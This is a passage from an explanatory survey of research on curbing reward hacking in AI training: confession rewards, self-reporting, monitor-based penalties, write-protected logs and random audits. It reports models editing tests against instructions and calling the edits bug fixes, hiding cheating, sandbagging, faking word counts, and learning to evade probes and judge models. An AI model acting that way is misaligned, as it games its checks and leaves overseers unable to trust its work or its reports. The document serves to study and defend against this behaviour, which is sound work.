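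The design doesn't protect the reward function's inputs. An agent that puts pictures of diamonds on its camera lens still gets a high score from the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of the camera image, which requires a reward function that can interpret those beliefs correctly. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave building and testing practical training methods to later work.

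### Rewarding honest reports separately

An agent's own account of its work could reveal cheating that a grader missed, but agents often don't mention the cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks with contradictory tests. Only 72 of the 264 runs with cheating (27%) ended with the model clearly explaining the conflict to the user. One model edited the test file in 18 runs despite an instruction not to, and described the edit as fixing a bug.

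OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report when they fail to follow instructions. After the model answers, it is then asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, records whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. One reward model scores the answer, and another scores only the honesty of the confession. The confession's score never affects the answer's reward.

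If a single reward covered both task performance and honest reporting, a model that admitted to a hack could lose the points the hack had earned, so it would have an incentive to hide it. With separate rewards, the model keeps those points and earns more for admitting the hack.

The confession judge can also make mistakes, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty can still bring a model more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking has the higher expected reward. If the model then denies the hack, it might also fool the confession judge 50% of the time. But an admission is easy to support with evidence, and if the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time, admitting the hack is the better choice.

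OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported was higher. If the model broke its instructions half the time, for instance, 8.8% of its misbehaviour would have gone unreported.

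In another experiment, a weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and it learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences with false word counts. The judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers, but the model came to admit them nearly every time in its confessions.

Barak and colleagues found that a newer round of training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour on most tests. The apparent exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which many models admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from greater honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and a check of its errors at that stage found no deliberate omissions, so the training may mainly have made its confessions more thorough.

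Confessions report bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and a model cannot confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI says this kind of confusion explains almost all the cases that confessions missed. Developers may also be tempted to penalise answers based on what the model confesses, which would again give it a reason to hide a hack.

Other researchers have trained self-reporting in different ways. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors, which also made the models more likely to admit to hidden objectives when questioned. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small add-on to report honestly. The add-on is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training it cannot make the answers worse. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to flag its own covert misbehaviour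 as it acted, which reduced the rate of successful, undetected misbehaviour from 56% to 6%.

A reward for admitting faults, as opposed to one for accuracy, has to be the right size. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether programs were correct. A verdict of "correct" always earned b, because tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs. A verdict of "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model can find such an input for a buggy program with probability p, honesty pays when

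p × r > b

One model had a p of 0.735, so if b is 1, r has to be more than about 1.36 for p × r to exceed b. The model didn't end up calling most buggy programs correct in any of the runs above this threshold. But when p × r was three times b, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

### Penalising detected cheating

A more direct approach is to monitor the model for cheating during training and penalise it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model could cheat by overwriting tests in coding tasks, agreeing with patients' wrong guesses in medical chats, and inventing facts in biographies. One kind of monitor was a probe that read the model's internal activity, and the other was a larger language model that judged its output.

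The coding rewards show how accurate a monitor has to be. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, so a hack earned 3.5. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and earned 1.55 on average. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the averages become

hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

At 80% accuracy, a hack would average 1.1 and an honest attempt 0.95, so hacking would pay again.

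Monitors became less accurate because models learned to evade them. Most coding runs with a simple penalty still ended in hacking. Models trained against a probe first cheated in ways the probe already missed, then changed their internal activity so that it missed more. Models trained against a judge learned to make their cheating look innocent. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the concealment also worked on three other judges not used in the training, whose accuracy fell by 30% to 34%.

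Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose mistakes were random, so a model could not learn to exploit them. Even at 70% accuracy, these monitors did at least as well as the real ones, some of which had been more accurate before training. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work.

Larger or more frequent penalties reduced hacking but made evasion more likely. With the heaviest penalties, some models stopped producing correct programs. One alternative was to drop flagged attempts from training without penalising them. When probes flagged the attempts, this stopped the models from changing their internal activity, but some still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Making the tasks easier also helped, because honest attempts then receive more reward. Without any monitor, all the runs on the hard coding problems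 ended in hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set.

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, monitors that flagged more attempts, and either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped flagged attempts. In the medical chats, both monitors reduced cheating to about the level of a model trained with no opportunity to cheat, with little or no loss in performance. In the biographies, the judge lowered the cheating rate by 86 percentage points and the probe by only 9. They conclude that no method in any of their experiments fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. They tested only one small model, and a larger one might be better at evasion.

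### Protected logs and random audits

Some protection needs no change to training. A separate program can log what the agent does in a file that the agent cannot write to, and a grader can run its own copy of the tests instead of the one in the agent's folder. Claude models cheated on the software repairs in *ImpossibleBench* mostly by editing the tests, and a separate copy would have stopped this. But Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

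Write protection stops an agent from changing an entry, but not from influencing the events that the entry describes. An agent that puts fake diamonds on its camera lens never touches the log, which records what the camera shows. A delivery robot could keep its record clean by leaving the difficult parcels to other robots. A customer-service agent could ask only satisfied customers to confirm that their problem was solved. Every entry would be genuine, but the record would overstate how well the system works.

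Finding such problems takes evidence from outside the record. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one of two buttons pays a point and a scorekeeper reports the results. If the reports suddenly favour the other button, either the payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result. Playing longer does not help, because both explanations predict the same reports, but an independent check of one round shows which is correct.

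Random audits apply such checks to a sample of entries. The agent should not know in advance which entries are in the sample, just as a forecaster scored on a random half of the rounds cannot know which errors will count. In the earlier example of an agent that earned 0.7 by honest work, tampering stopped being the better option once the chance of detection reached 15%. Auditing 15% of its tasks would be enough if audits always found the tampering, or 30% if they found it half the time.

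Audits also catch accidental recording errors. Suppose the bakery's true miss rate is 20%, but its log records half of all misses as hits. The recorded miss rate is then 10%, and about 11% of the recorded hits are really misses. If someone checked 100 recorded hits at random, perhaps by asking staff whether the shop had sold out, they would expect to find about 11 misses.

Audits take work because someone has to find out what really happened. A language model could do them, but it may wrongly accuse honest scorekeepers. Nik Khah gave three large models from 2024 the scorekeeper's reports and one verified result. They caught a lying scorekeeper at least 93% of the time, but a model with 72 billion parameters also accused an honest one of lying in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. If 5% of scorekeepers were lying and an auditor caught them all but wrongly accused 38% of the rest, only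 about 12% of its accusations would be correct. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do better. In this game, an audit only has to compare two numbers, which a line of ordinary code can do without a language model.
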